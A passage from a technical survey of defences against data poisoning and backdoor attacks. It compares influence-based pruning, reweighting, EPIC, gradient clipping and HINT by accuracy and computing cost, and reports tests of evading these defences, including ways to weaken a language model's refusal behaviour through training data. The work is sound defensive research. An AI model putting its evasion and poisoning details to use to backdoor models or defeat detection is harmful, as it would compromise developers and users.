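No published experiment seems to test this directly by recording the weights of clean-label poisons during training. The closest evidence concerns RONI (reject on negative impact), an older defence that assumes a poison will lower the model's accuracy. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which RONI failed against a targeted attack. This supports the general point that poisons need not harm accuracy. But RONI accepts or rejects whole examples, whereas reweighting can reduce a poison's weight at the training steps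 where the poison matters.

The weights may also not stay high. The low-loss penalty applies here too, so a poison's weight will tend to shrink once the model has learned it. Clean examples also tend to lose weight once learned, so this doesn't single out the poisons.

*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) gives a better reason. It finds that the poisons responsible for an attack's success have gradients that move away from those of their own class during training. The second term in the formula could then become large and negative, particularly if the trusted set includes correctly labelled images that resemble the target. A small trusted set may not include such images. It needs only enough images to represent ordinary accuracy, and in one of the label-noise experiments, using more than about 100 images brought no further gain.

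A useful test would track the weights of the effective poisons separately from the rest, and vary how closely the trusted images resemble the target. Until someone runs it, the argument is a reason not to rely on a trusted set against clean-label attacks, but it doesn't show that reweighting would fail.

### EPIC: deleting isolated examples during training

Yang and colleagues propose EPIC (effective poison identification), a defence that needs neither a known target nor trusted data. It permanently deletes examples during a single training run. This is closer to pruning than to reweighting, because each example's weight is either 1 or 0 and stays at 0 once the example is deleted. But the defender doesn't have to wait for an error before using it.

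The method relies on the finding that an attack may need only some of its poisons. In 2022, Yang and colleagues took an attack on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons and looked for the smallest group that could sustain it. This was 40 images (8%) when the network was trained from scratch, but about 90% of the poisons when only the last layer was trained. According to them, small changes to an image's pixels can rarely bring its gradient across the whole network close to the target's. The last layer's gradient has far fewer entries and is easier to match.

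Effective poisons start from different images, and their gradients approach the target's along different paths. After a few epochs, these gradients resemble neither those of their own class nor one another, but they can still align with the target's. If each has a cosine of 0.5 with the target's gradient and they have nothing else in common, the cosine between any two of them is only 0.25. EPIC identifies poisons by this isolation, whereas influence-based pruning uses their alignment with the target.

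This account differs from Hammoudeh and Lowd's argument that poisons resemble one another. Both might be true if the resemblance is strongest among the ineffective poisons, which Yang and colleagues found in larger clusters. The two groups also studied different attacks.

EPIC first trains normally for 10 to 30 epochs. Then, at intervals of a few epochs, it takes each class separately and chooses a set S of k examples, called medoids, so that every example in the class has a medoid with a similar gradient:

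$$\min_{|S|\le k}\;\sum_i\,\min_{j\in S}\lVert g_i-g_j\rVert$$

An exact solution would take too long, so EPIC uses a greedy search that adds one medoid at a time, choosing the one that most improves the total. To save computation, it measures distances between examples' gradients with respect to the last layer's input. It then assigns every example to its nearest medoid. EPIC treats a medoid with no other examples assigned to it as isolated and deletes it from the training set before training continues.

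| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Attack success, without and with EPIC | Clean accuracy, without and with EPIC |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching, from scratch | 45% and 1% | 94.95% and 90.26% |
| Sleeper Agent, from scratch | 78.54% and 11.55% | 94.42% and 88.28% |
| Bullseye Polytope, last layer only | 86% and 1% | 94.69% and 94.80% |
| Feature collision, last layer only | 40% and 0% | 94.68% and 94.81% |
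| Bullseye Polytope, fine-tuning the whole network | 80% and 0% | 92.24% and 92.38% |

Sleeper Agent is a backdoor attack that uses gradient matching and hides its trigger from anyone who inspects the training images. Bullseye Polytope refines the convex-polytope attack by placing the target near the centre of the poisons' features.

The loss of accuracy in training from scratch depends on the number of medoids. With medoids equal to 10% of the data, gradient matching succeeded 2.3% of the time and accuracy was 92.50%. With 30%, gradient matching succeeded only 0.7% of the time, but accuracy dropped to 87.05%. More medoids mean smaller groups, so more clean examples end up alone. Some of these are probably unusual images that the model needs in order to recognise others like them.

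Deleting the examples with the highest loss or the lowest confidence doesn't work as well. Yang and colleagues found that these rules removed more clean images and missed many effective poisons, which is consistent with evidence that poisons can have low loss.

*HINT* (Van, Carey and Wu, 2023) later reported less favourable results for EPIC, from five trials of each attack. EPIC stopped gradient matching every time, but when the attacker poisoned the data for training a new classifier on fixed features, Bullseye Polytope still succeeded in four trials and feature collision in three. The conditions were harder than in the original tests. The pixel limit for Bullseye Polytope was twice as large, and 490 of the 4,900 images used to train the classifier were poisons, or 10% instead of 1%. Poisons that make up so much of the data may no longer be isolated. Five trials are too few for precise rates,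 but they show that EPIC's near-perfect results don't hold in every set-up.

### Clipping gradients and altering images

Other defences limit the effect of suspicious examples without deciding which ones to delete. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), a training method designed to protect the privacy of the training data, shortens every gradient that exceeds a maximum length C and adds random noise. The clipping part is another form of reweighting, with the weight

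$$w_i=\min\left(1,\;\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right)$$

This weight depends only on the gradient's length, not its direction. Hong and colleagues chose the method because poison gradients in their 2020 experiments were longer than clean ones and pointed in different directions. It prevented a clean-label attack with a single poison and forced attackers who used several poisons to use more. But Hammoudeh and Lowd found that gradient length was a poor way to identify poisons in the attacks they tested, and clipping does little to a poison whose gradient is already short. The findings may differ because, in some of their experiments, Hong and colleagues introduced the poisons after the model had learned the clean data, when clean gradients were short.

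The noise that DP-SGD adds can also disrupt the attack, but it disrupts ordinary learning too. In 2022 tests by Yang and colleagues, DP-SGD reduced the success rate of gradient-matching attacks from 45% to 2%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.95% to 80.71%.

HINT, the method of Van and colleagues, keeps every example at full weight but changes some of the images. After a few epochs, it computes each training example's influence on the loss over 1,000 validation images and selects the half with the strongest influence in either direction. It then uses the influence function's derivative with respect to each pixel to add faint noise to those images that should lower the validation loss. In 2023 tests, four targeted attacks succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without a defence. Against HINT, gradient matching succeeded in none of five trials and the other three attacks succeeded in one of five each.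 Accuracy under gradient matching fell only from 93.69% to 92.99%.

HINT also uses a validation set that doesn't contain the target, so its results suggest that such a set can help against clean-label attacks. They don't show whether reweighting with such a set would help, because HINT alters helpful examples as well as harmful ones. It can therefore disturb a poison that appears to improve accuracy, whereas reweighting would give that poison more weight.

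### When deleting influential examples does no better than chance

Several studies of language models had found that deleting or upweighting influential examples changed a model's behaviour little more than doing the same to random ones. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether this was because the influence scores identified the wrong examples or because changing examples' weights is the wrong intervention.

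Researchers fine-tuned four open-weight models with one to seven billion parameters on 64,000 ordinary instructions and responses. The main behaviour they studied was abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used an influence function with EK-FAC to rank the examples by their effect on 300 abstaining answers from the models. They took the 1,600 examples predicted to strengthen abstention most and the 1,600 predicted to weaken it most. They then deleted each group (a weight of 0), upweighted it (a weight of 2), or replaced its responses with ones that abstained or complied. After each change, they retrained from the same base model with the data in the same order.

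Deletion and upweighting had unstable effects that didn't reliably exceed those of random selection and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Trying other weights and halving or doubling the group size showed no clear pattern either. Rewriting the responses worked much better. Giving abstaining responses to the examples predicted to weaken abstention raised OLMo2-7B's abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 46.9% to 63.3%. Doing the same to random examples raised it only to 50.2%.

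Luo and colleagues also found this contrast when the behaviour was refusing harmful requests. The table gives OLMo2-7B's scores on one set of harmful prompts. Higher scores are better, and the model scored 0.792 when trained on the unchanged data.

| Change to the selected examples | Predicted to weaken refusal | Predicted to strengthen refusal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.763 |
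| Given double weight | 0.784 | 0.779 | 0.793 |
| Responses rewritten to refuse | 0.831 | 0.880 | 0.795 |
| Responses rewritten to comply | 0.471 | 0.334 | 0.346 |

Deleting the highest-ranked examples gave the same score as deleting the lowest-ranked ones. Influence helped choose which responses to rewrite as refusals, but in the last row, rewriting random examples did almost as much damage as rewriting those predicted to strengthen refusal. The advantage of influence-based selection therefore also depends on the change made to the data and on the test.

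The deletion results bear directly on pruning, because Luo and colleagues removed whole examples and retrained, as a defender would. But nobody had planted any of the examples, and abstention and refusal are general behaviours, so after 1,600 examples were deleted, a model could still learn much the same thing from the other 62,400. A targeted attack usually depends on a small group of poisons, because a model doesn't learn the error from the clean data, so removing that group can have a large effect, as it did in the TraceGuard tests.

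The results suggest that pruning may fail when the influence behind an error is spread across many examples, whether ordinary data or redundant poisons. They also do not support halving the weight of suspicious examples as a compromise between keeping and deleting them.

Rewriting may suit some poisoned text, because a corrected response teaches the model the opposite of what the attacker wanted. Luo and colleagues didn't test this on planted examples. Rewriting wouldn't work for a clean-label image, because its label is already correct.

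### The methods side by side

With pruning, the defender keeps a list of the deleted examples and can restore any of them before retraining again. With methods that act during training, the defender has to start a new training run to undo their effect on a finished model.

| Method | When it acts | What the defender needs | Can it be undone? | Training runs | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
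| Influence-based pruning | After an error | The target, its wrong label and the training data, often with checkpoints | Yes, by restoring examples and retraining | The original run and at least one retraining | Clean examples outrank the poisons, or enough poisons remain |
| Reweighting with a trusted set | At every step | A small trusted set | Weights change at the next step, but the finished model needs a new run | One, about three times as long | Poisons that help on trusted data may keep their weight (untested) |
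| EPIC | Every few epochs | No target or trusted data, but a choice of how many medoids to use | Only with a new run | One | Unusual clean examples disappear, or the poisons aren't isolated |
| Clipping with noise | At every step | A maximum gradient length and a noise level | Only with a new run | One | Accuracy falls sharply |
| HINT | At a few chosen epochs | A validation set | The original images remain, but the model needs a new run | One | The noise is too weak to counter the poisons, or strong enough to spoil the images |

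## What does pruning cost in accuracy and computation?

Pruning deletes clean examples along with the poisons, and losing the clean examples may make the retrained model less accurate. Pruning also takes computing time to score the training set and then retrain the model.

### From precision to deleted examples

Published tests usually report precision and recall. Together with the number of poisons P, these give the number of examples that a method flags:

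$$\text{flagged}=\frac{\text{recall}\times P}{\text{precision}},\qquad \text{clean examples lost}=\text{flagged}\times(1-\text{precision})$$

Li and colleagues put 500 frequency-trigger poisons among CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Δ-Influence found every poison, but its precision was 13.3%, so about 3,260 of the roughly 3,760 images it flagged were clean. Plain EK-FAC also found every poison, but its precision was 2.9%, so it flagged about 17,200 images, about a third of the training set.

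The table applies the formula to all six CIFAR tests, with results rounded to the nearest hundred. The middle column covers a version of Δ-Influence that changes the target's label but doesn't distort its image.

| Dataset and attack | Poisons | Flagged by Δ-Influence | Flagged with label changes only | Flagged by EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, frequency trigger | 500 | 3,800 | 7,900 | 17,200 |
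| CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | 500 | 2,900 | 10,100 | 10,900 |
| CIFAR-10, patch trigger | 500 | 2,800 | 12,200 | 12,000 |
| CIFAR-100, frequency trigger | 125 | 4,300 | 11,400 | 13,400 |
| CIFAR-100, Witches' Brew | 125 | 3,700 | 11,500 | 14,800 |
| CIFAR-100, patch trigger | 350 | 900 | 11,200 | 7,700 |

These counts are approximate because the published rates are rounded averages over three random seeds. EK-FAC's precision of 0.4% against Witches' Brew on CIFAR-100 could correspond to between about 13,100 and 16,900 flagged images. Averaging also tends to make the estimates too low. If a method with full recall had a precision of 10% in one run and 16.6% in another, it would flag 5,000 images in the first and about 3,000 in the second. The actual average would be about 4,000, but the average precision of 13.3% gives an estimate of 3,760.

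Precision alone is a poor measure of how many images pruning removes. Against the frequency trigger, Δ-Influence on CIFAR-100 and EK-FAC on CIFAR-10 both had 2.9% precision, but Δ-Influence flagged a quarter as many images because there were a quarter as many poisons to find.

The middle column shows how much clean data the image distortions keep from being flagged. Without them, Δ-Influence flagged at least twice as many images in every test, and about twelve times as many in one. Distorting the image without changing the label made it flag too few. Against the frequency trigger on CIFAR-10, it flagged only about 460 images and missed nearly three quarters of the poisons.

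### Accuracy after pruning

In 2022, Hammoudeh and Lowd found that pruning caused almost no loss of accuracy. Their removal loop with GAS deleted an average of 0.02% to 0.5% of the clean data, depending on the attack. Average clean accuracy didn't change for the speech backdoor or the convex-polytope attack, fell by 0.1 points for the image backdoor and rose by 0.2 points for the text attack. The worst single case was a backdoor that spread faint noise over images of aeroplanes so that the model classified them as birds. The loop removed 1.39% of the clean images in that case, and accuracy fell by 0.4 points, from 93.7%. With GAS-L, the figures were 1.55% and 0.5 points.

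The losses in the tests by Li and colleagues were larger. After Δ-Influence had removed its flagged images, the model attacked with Witches' Brew had 91.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 71.9% on CIFAR-100. When the researchers instead removed only the poisons that the method had missed, accuracy was 92.2% and 72.8%. Those models had kept all their clean data, so the differences of 1.2 and 0.9 points are a reasonable estimate of the accuracy lost by wrongly deleting clean images. EPIC lost nearly five points in its own tests when defending against gradient matching.

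To remove most of the Witches' Brew poisons from CIFAR-10, Δ-Influence would have had to remove most of the clean data too. Its area under the ROC curve, the chance that a randomly chosen poison ranks above a randomly chosen clean image, was only 0.38. It could stop the attack without losing that much clean data only because the attack depended on the few poisons that Δ-Influence found.

On Imagenette, Li and colleagues also measured how accuracy depends on the number of known targets. With several targets, the defender can average the EK-FAC scores or flag only the examples that score highly for nearly all the targets ("combined" in the table). The table shows clean accuracy after retraining.

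| Attack and known targets | EK-FAC, averaged | EK-FAC, combined | Δ-Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch trigger (BadNet), 1 target | 68.7% | – | 79.7% |
| Patch trigger, 5 targets | 73.3% | 75.4% | 80.0% |
| Patch trigger, 10 targets | 75.8% | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| Frequency trigger, 1 target | 72.4% | – | 75.4% |
| Frequency trigger, 5 targets | 74.4% | 74.0% | 76.6% |
| Frequency trigger, 10 targets | 74.1% | 73.6% | 75.0% |

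All of these runs undid the attack, so the methods differ mainly in how much accuracy they lost. Using ten targets instead of one raised accuracy by 7.1 points for EK-FAC against the patch trigger. Extra targets added at most 0.3 points for Δ-Influence, which had deleted much less clean data to begin with.

The frequency-trigger results support Li and colleagues' conclusion that more targets mean higher precision, but not their conclusion that accuracy rises as a result. Δ-Influence had better precision with ten targets than with one or five, yet accuracy was 1.6 points lower with ten than with five. Combining EK-FAC's scores for ten targets cut the number of clean images deleted from about 2,000 to 930, but accuracy was half a point lower than with averaging. With so few training runs, differences of a point or so may be due to chance.

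### The comparison with a nearest-neighbour filter

Hammoudeh and Lowd's loop removed at most 0.04% of the clean data in any set-up of the convex-polytope attack. They compare it with the Deep k-NN filter of Peri and colleagues, which removed 4.3% in its test against the same attack.

The percentages exaggerate the difference because the training sets were such different sizes. Peri and colleagues filtered a fine-tuning set of only 500 images, so 4.3% was about 21 images, compared with the loop's average of about five out of nearly 25,000. The filter also removed all 510 poisons in 102 attacks without using any information about the targets, while the loop stopped with about a third of the poisons still in the data. Accuracy after filtering was 93.9%, close to the roughly 94% that the same kinds of network reach with ordinary training.

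The same filter removed only 0.6% of the clean images in the feature-collision test, so the 4.3% isn't a general figure for nearest-neighbour filtering.

### Why the reported costs differ so much

Δ-Influence deleted about 6.6% of the clean images in the CIFAR-10 frequency-trigger test, while GAS deleted at most 0.5% on average in each of the four attacks it was tested against. The experiments differ in too many ways to show that GAS generally deletes a smaller share of clean images.

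The GAS tests used easier tasks. Their image-backdoor models had only two classes, whereas Li and colleagues trained models on ten or a hundred. A two-class model may need fewer examples to learn its boundary, so more of them could be removed with little loss of accuracy.

Pretraining also protects accuracy, because a pretrained network has already learned most of its features from data that the defender doesn't prune. In one test by Peri and colleagues, deleting a random 10% of the images before fine-tuning gave an accuracy of 74.5%, compared with 74.6% after their own much lighter filtering. (They describe this control as deleting 1%, but it removed 84 of 800 poisons, which fits 10%.) The convex-polytope and text attacks in the GAS tests both used pretrained networks. But the speech and image-backdoor models started from random parameters and also lost hardly any accuracy, so pretraining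 doesn't explain the whole difference.

The stopping rules also matter, because the GAS loop stops as soon as the target's label changes, while Δ-Influence does not check whether a smaller deletion would have been enough.

The GAS loop applies its threshold to anomaly scores. If these followed a normal distribution, a threshold of 3 would flag only about 0.13% of them. Δ-Influence instead applies its threshold to the raw change in a score, so at a threshold of 0, any fall counts. Li and colleagues tried thresholds of 0, −1, −5, −10 and −100 and found that 0 was generally a good starting point. If the method flags examples whose scores fall for at least nine of ten altered copies, and each clean example's score is equally likely to rise or fall for each copy, independently of the others, it would flag about 1.07% of clean examples, or about 530 of CIFAR-10's 49,500 clean images. The real number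 is higher, partly because the changes aren't independent.

Plain EK-FAC may also look worse than it is because Li and colleagues tried only thresholds of 0, 10, 100 and 500 for it. A finer search might have found a threshold that still removed the poisons while removing fewer clean images. However, EK-FAC's ranking was also slightly worse for the CIFAR-10 frequency trigger, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.89 against 0.96.

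No one seems to have compared GAS and Δ-Influence under matched conditions. Such a comparison would use the same poisoned training sets and random seeds for both methods, and set each method's threshold so that the attack has the same low success rate after retraining. Any difference in clean accuracy would then be due to the methods.

### Which clean examples are lost?

A pruning method is more likely to wrongly remove some clean examples than others. GAS flags clean examples whose gradients point the same way as the target's, and these probably resemble the target or carry the label that the model wrongly gave it. Δ-Influence is likely to make similar mistakes, because the score of a clean example that strongly supported the error can drop further.

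If the model labelled an aeroplane "frog", pruning might remove mostly frog images, particularly those with a pale, plain background that resembles the sky. The training set may contain only a few such images. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that deep networks can learn a rare case from one or two examples, so removing even a few could reduce accuracy on images like these.

Average accuracy can hide damage concentrated in one class. Each CIFAR-10 class makes up a tenth of the test set, so a 12-point loss in a single class lowers the average by only 1.2 points, the same drop as Δ-Influence caused in the Witches' Brew test. The roughly 3,260 clean images lost in the frequency-trigger test would be 6.6% of every class if spread evenly, but 65% of one class if they all had the same label. On CIFAR-100, a model could misclassify every test image in one class while average accuracy fell by less than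 a point.

Li and colleagues and Hammoudeh and Lowd report accuracy after pruning as an average over all classes, so their results don't show how unevenly the losses fall across classes. Peri and colleagues give a little evidence about this for their own filter. In an example with a single network, it removed only two clean images, both from the target's true class rather than the class whose label the attacker wanted. Pruning by influence score may shift the losses to that class, because the score measures support for the wrong label.

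A nearest-neighbour filter is particularly risky for small classes. Peri and colleagues recommend comparing each image with a number of neighbours between one and two times the size of the largest class. With more neighbours, other classes can outvote an ordinary image's own class. For unbalanced data, they first copy the examples in small classes until all classes are the same size, which raised test accuracy by as much as 8% when the target's class was very small. Copying wouldn't change an example's influence score the way it changes a neighbour vote, so this fix doesn't transfer directly to influence-based pruning.

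Deleting the poisons themselves can also deplete a class. In the patch attack that Li and colleagues describe, the attacker adds a patch to images from one victim class and changes their labels. The Imagenette version of the attack used 858 poisons, and Imagenette has about 950 training images per class. If all the poisons came from one class, even perfect pruning would leave it with about a tenth of its images. The defender could instead restore the images' correct labels, which might also teach the model to ignore the patch.

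A test of whether influence-based pruning removes unusually useful examples would delete the same poisons and an equal number of random clean examples, then compare accuracy class by class. The existing controls don't do this. Hammoudeh and Lowd compared influence-based removal with random removal, but they counted errors on one chosen image, not across the test set. Peri and colleagues measured overall accuracy after random deletion in the convex-polytope test. Accuracy was 91.3% after they removed a random 10% of the clean images and 93.4% after they removed the 9.1% farthest from the centres of their classes. However, random deletion also left most of the poisons in place, which may have lowered accuracy.

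The Imagenette results come closer to a controlled comparison. Against the patch trigger, Δ-Influence (one target) and combined EK-FAC (ten targets) each removed roughly 900 clean images, but accuracy was 79.7% with Δ-Influence and 77.8% with EK-FAC. EK-FAC may have deleted images that were more useful, though the gap is not much larger than the unexplained differences in the frequency-trigger results.

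Until better tests exist, defenders can check how pruning affects their own models. The removal limit that Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest could depend on how much the loss rises on held-out data. Applying the limit to each class separately would reveal harm to individual classes that an overall average hides.

### The computing bill

GAS needs the gradient of every training example at every checkpoint. Hammoudeh and Lowd saved three to five checkpoints per epoch, so scoring one target took three to five times as many example gradients as the original training. Training the convex-polytope model for 30 epochs on 25,000 images took 750,000 example gradients, and scoring one target at 150 checkpoints took 3.75 million.

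Storage needs are modest by comparison. The network in that test has about 6.6 million parameters, so 150 checkpoints take up about 4 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter. Keeping every example's gradient for even one checkpoint would take about 650 gigabytes. GAS avoids this by discarding each gradient after adding its contribution to the example's score.

The table gives the average running times that Hammoudeh and Lowd measured in 2022 on one Nvidia Tesla K80, already an old graphics processor. Scoring several test inputs together takes less time per input because the inputs can share the training gradients. The number of inputs scored together is in brackets.

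| Attack | Checkpoints | GAS, one input | GAS, per input when shared | Influence function, one input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 90 | 43 minutes | 8 minutes (20) | 77 minutes |
| Image backdoor | 50 | 2.6 hours | 25 minutes (16) | 1.8 hours |
| Convex polytope | 150 | 6.7 hours | 35 minutes (135) | 4.3 hours |
| Text poisoning | 12 | 7.7 hours | 2.5 hours (5) | 5.9 hours |

Sharing does little for a defender who has seen only one error, but it is more useful for screening many inputs for possible targets. The Deep k-NN filter took about four minutes because it needs each example's features but no gradients.

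Computation time falls in proportion to the number of checkpoints used, but using fewer can worsen the ranking. With the final checkpoint alone, the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.89 to 0.68 for the bird-to-dog convex-polytope attack and from 0.99 to 0.86 for one image backdoor. For another image backdoor, it stayed above 0.99. A defender who didn't save checkpoints during training could still find many poisons using only the final parameters.

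Each round of the removal loop repeats both the scoring and the retraining. In the convex-polytope test, one round takes the equivalent of 180 passes through the data, 150 for scoring and 30 for retraining. Three rounds would take 540 passes, 18 times as many as the original training run. Checking the result by training five models each on the pruned data, the full data and randomly pruned data would take another 450 passes.

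Δ-Influence needs one round of scoring and uses only the final model. Li and colleagues report that detection took about half an hour on Imagenette with one Nvidia A100. The times for GAS were measured on a K80, a far slower processor, so they can't be compared directly with this one. Li and colleagues also had to search for a threshold, and testing candidates by retraining would add a training run for each one.

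### Cheaper substitutes for retraining

Retraining from scratch guarantees that the deleted examples have no influence on the new parameters, but for a large model it may require more computation than any other step. Li and colleagues tested four alternatives, applying each to the examples that Δ-Influence had flagged.

Continued training on the retained data worked best. The defender keeps the poisoned model's parameters and trains further without the flagged examples, so that their effect on the model gradually fades. This undid the attacks about as well as full retraining and kept accuracy high, with less computation. On Imagenette, accuracy was notably higher than after full retraining, perhaps because the model kept some of what it had learned from the wrongly flagged images.

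SCRUB, a method based on gradient ascent, moves the parameters in the direction that raises the loss on the flagged examples. This removed the attacks but also lowered accuracy, because 87% of the flagged images were clean and most of the ascent therefore made the model worse at classifying correctly labelled images. EK-FAC and two activation-based filters were less precise. When SCRUB used the examples flagged by any one of these three, it removed the attacks but left the models no better than randomly initialised ones.

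SSD (selective synaptic dampening) shrinks the parameters that matter most for the flagged examples. It is fast, but the model lost accuracy when many of those examples were clean. SSD was also sensitive to its settings, and Li and colleagues tried nine combinations of them in each experiment and kept the best. The fourth substitute, BadT, trains the model to imitate an incompetent "teacher" network on the flagged examples, and it failed to remove the attacks.

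Continued training is therefore the most promising way to save computation, but it may not work as well against other attacks or on other models. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which the available substitutes failed against Witches' Brew even when the defender knew every poison. A defender could use continued training to test several deletions with little computation, then retrain from scratch once to confirm the best one.

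Hammoudeh and Lowd note that if the attack affects only one known input, the defender could simply add a rule that gives this input its correct label. This removes no clean data and takes almost no computation. But the model would still contain the error, and a slightly different photograph of the same object might not match the rule.

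## Can an attacker who knows the defence defeat it?

Most attackers in tests so far did not try to evade influence scores. An attacker who expects influence-based pruning could try to keep the poisons' scores low, or plant data that leads the defender to delete useful examples. Hammoudeh and Lowd say their defence may fail if there are too few poisons to form a visible upper tail, if there are so many that they are no longer outliers, or if the poisons appear no more influential on the target than clean examples do.

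### Too few poisons or too many

The tail test uses the κ-th largest anomaly score, so an attack with fewer than κ poisons can escape it. Hammoudeh and Lowd consider this a risk only when the target is easy to influence. Shafahi and colleagues showed with a single-poison attack that such targets exist for networks in which only the last layer is trained. Xu and colleagues argue that defenders should identify the most vulnerable inputs in advance and protect those.

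A defender who already knows the target is less vulnerable, because the removal loop deletes any example with a high enough score, even if there are only a few. When the text attack used only ten poisons, GAS still ranked them almost perfectly (an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.999). With fewer than ten, the attack became unreliable.

Finding an unknown target was harder. In the speech backdoor, Hammoudeh and Lowd reduced the number of poisoned recordings in the training data to as few as six. They also lowered κ to match the number of poisons, which a real defender wouldn't know. Even so, the average score for finding targets fell from 0.96 in the largest attack to 0.80 in the smallest.

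Hammoudeh and Lowd give 10% of the training data as an example of too many poisons. Whether that many would hide the poisons depends on how the defender calculates the median and the spread Q. If the clean scores follow a normal distribution and the defender uses the whole training set, the poisons raise Q by only about 20% to 25%, so those with very high scores would still stand out.

The danger is greater if the defender uses only examples with the target's predicted label, as Hammoudeh and Lowd recommend for models with several classes. Suppose an attacker adds 5,000 poisons labelled "frog" to CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 real frog images. The poisons then make up about 9% of the training set but half of the frogs, so the median and Q no longer describe clean data. The highest poison share Hammoudeh and Lowd tried in a single attack was 5%, and GAS ranked those poisons well. They think an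 attacker who controls a tenth of the data would be hard to stop without further assumptions.

### Does a successful poison have to align with its target?

Hammoudeh and Lowd argue that poisons must align with the target at some point during training for the attack to succeed. An attacker might give the poisons harmless-looking gradients at the end of training, but a score that also uses earlier checkpoints could still find them. The attacker also doesn't know the random seed, so the poisons have to work across many possible training runs.

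This argument is stronger for the poisons as a group than for each poison. Suppose there are P poisons with gradients of equal length, each with cosine c to the target's gradient and otherwise perpendicular to one another. The cosine between their sum and the target's gradient is

$$\cos_{\text{sum}}=\frac{c\sqrt{P}}{\sqrt{1+(P-1)c^2}}$$

If 500 poisons each have a cosine of only 0.05, their sum has a cosine of about 0.75. An attack can therefore work by combining many weakly aligned examples. Whether GAS can find them depends on how widely the cosines of clean examples vary, because a clean image that shares a label or background with the target could easily reach 0.05 too.

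A poison may also align with the target too briefly to raise its score noticeably. If its cosine is 0.5 at five of 150 checkpoints and zero at the rest, its average is below 0.02. A poison could also act indirectly, by changing the model so that later steps on clean examples lower the target's wrong-label loss. Gradient scores would then attribute the effect to the clean examples. None of the adaptive tests of GAS measured this effect.

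Gradient matching was not designed to evade the defence, but it comes close to meeting the third condition because Δ-Influence missed most of its poisons on CIFAR-10. However, the attack depended on the few poisons that Δ-Influence did find. This suggests that spreading influence evenly over many poisons is difficult in practice, although nobody had tried to make gradient matching do this.

Li, Xiao and colleagues start from a similar argument in TraceGuard, but apply it to the poisons as a group. A small set of poisons must together have enough influence to change the model, and that influence depends on how often the attack's pattern occurs and whether the poisons' gradients reinforce one another. The paper presents the link between this influence and its detection features as a prediction to test, not a guarantee. In stress tests where the attacker knew everything about TraceGuard, detection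 failed in some cases.

A poison can also have a large effect that the influence function underestimates. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, trace this error to the Hessian. The influence function keeps the curvature that an example contributes to the loss, although deleting the example would remove that curvature as well and let the parameters move further. For logistic regression, the correction is

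$$\text{RIF}_i=\frac{\text{IF}_i}{1-h_i},\qquad h_i=p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i^{\top}H^{-1}x_i$$

where IFᵢ is the ordinary estimate of how the parameters would move, pᵢ is the predicted probability of label 1, and H is the Hessian of the summed loss. The value hᵢ is close to 1 when the example itself supplies most of the curvature in its own direction. At 0.9, the ordinary estimate is only a tenth of the corrected one.

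Rubinstein and Hopkins tested this by adding mislabelled test images to a training set of trucks and cars. The ordinary influence function tended to underestimate the effect of removing such an image, while the rescaled version came much closer. They also describe a class of poisoning attacks that would defeat the ordinary influence function but not the rescaled one. The experiments used logistic regression, mostly on features from fixed networks, so they don't show how much rescaling would help when training a whole network.

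### Tests with poisons made to look uninfluential

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested GAS against two kinds of evasion in 2022. In the first, the attacker chose which images to turn into poisons for the image backdoor, taking the 150 of 2,000 candidates that GAS ranked least influential on a substitute model. The substitute had the same design, training settings, clean data and random starting parameters as the victim's model, which is more than their attacker would normally know.

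Choosing poisons this way lowered GAS's area under the precision-recall curve by about 7%, from nearly 1 to 0.93. TracInCP's score fell from 0.61 to 0.36 when the substitute model was clean, but rose to 0.77 when the substitute model already contained the backdoor. The attacker therefore gained little protection against GAS by choosing images this way, though this test measured only the ranking, not the result of removal.

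The second test used a stronger attacker, who altered the convex-polytope poisons both to cause the error and to lower an estimate of their GAS scores. The evasion lowered the area under the curve, which measures the quality of the ranking, from 0.73 to 0.68 on average over four pairs of classes. The table gives the results for each pair.

| Attack | Ranking without evasion | Ranking with evasion | Attack success with evasion | Evasive poisons removed |
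|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird to dog | 0.77 | 0.65 | 76.2% | 36.0% |
| Dog to bird | 0.66 | 0.56 | 57.1% | 21.6% |
| Frog to deer | 0.83 | 0.86 | 38.1% | 17.5% |
| Deer to frog | 0.67 | 0.66 | 81.0% | 85.0% |

With GAS, the score for finding the target among other inputs fell from 0.86 to 0.78. The layer-by-layer version's score fell further, from about 0.51 to 0.37. Each pair had at least ten trials, and results varied widely between trials, so differences of this size could partly be chance.

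The evasion needed so much memory that Hammoudeh and Lowd reduced the attack from 50 poisons to 40 and used fewer substitute models. These changes affected the ranking more than the evasion did. GAS averaged about 0.90 in the full-size attack, but only 0.73 in the smaller one before evasion. The smaller attack also succeeded less often, about 64% of the time compared with 78%. Most of the lost success therefore seems to come from the smaller set-up, so the evasion itself may have reduced the success rate very little.

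One result favours the defender. When Hammoudeh and Lowd computed GAS only at the network's pre-trained starting parameters, poisons designed to evade the score over a series of checkpoints were easier to find than ordinary ones, with an average of 0.73 compared with 0.65. A defender could compare the rankings from the checkpoints and the starting parameters, although an attacker who expected this could try to evade both.

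The removal loop corrected every analysed target and deleted an average of only 0.05% of the clean images. As before, the corrections follow from the stopping rule. In the frog-to-deer attack, the loop stopped after removing about seven of the 40 poisons, and Hammoudeh and Lowd do not report whether the error would return with another random seed.

These tests cover a narrow range of attacks. The attacker optimised the poisons against GAS in only one attack family, using small image networks and an approximate version of the score. To compute the exact score, the attacker would have to track how every change to a poison affects the whole of training. Hammoudeh and Lowd left out the text attack because it can only swap whole words, which gives the attacker less freedom. They also didn't test gradient matching, in which the attack's effect is already spread across the poisons. Their results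 are evidence that simple evasion doesn't defeat GAS, but a more capable attacker might do better.

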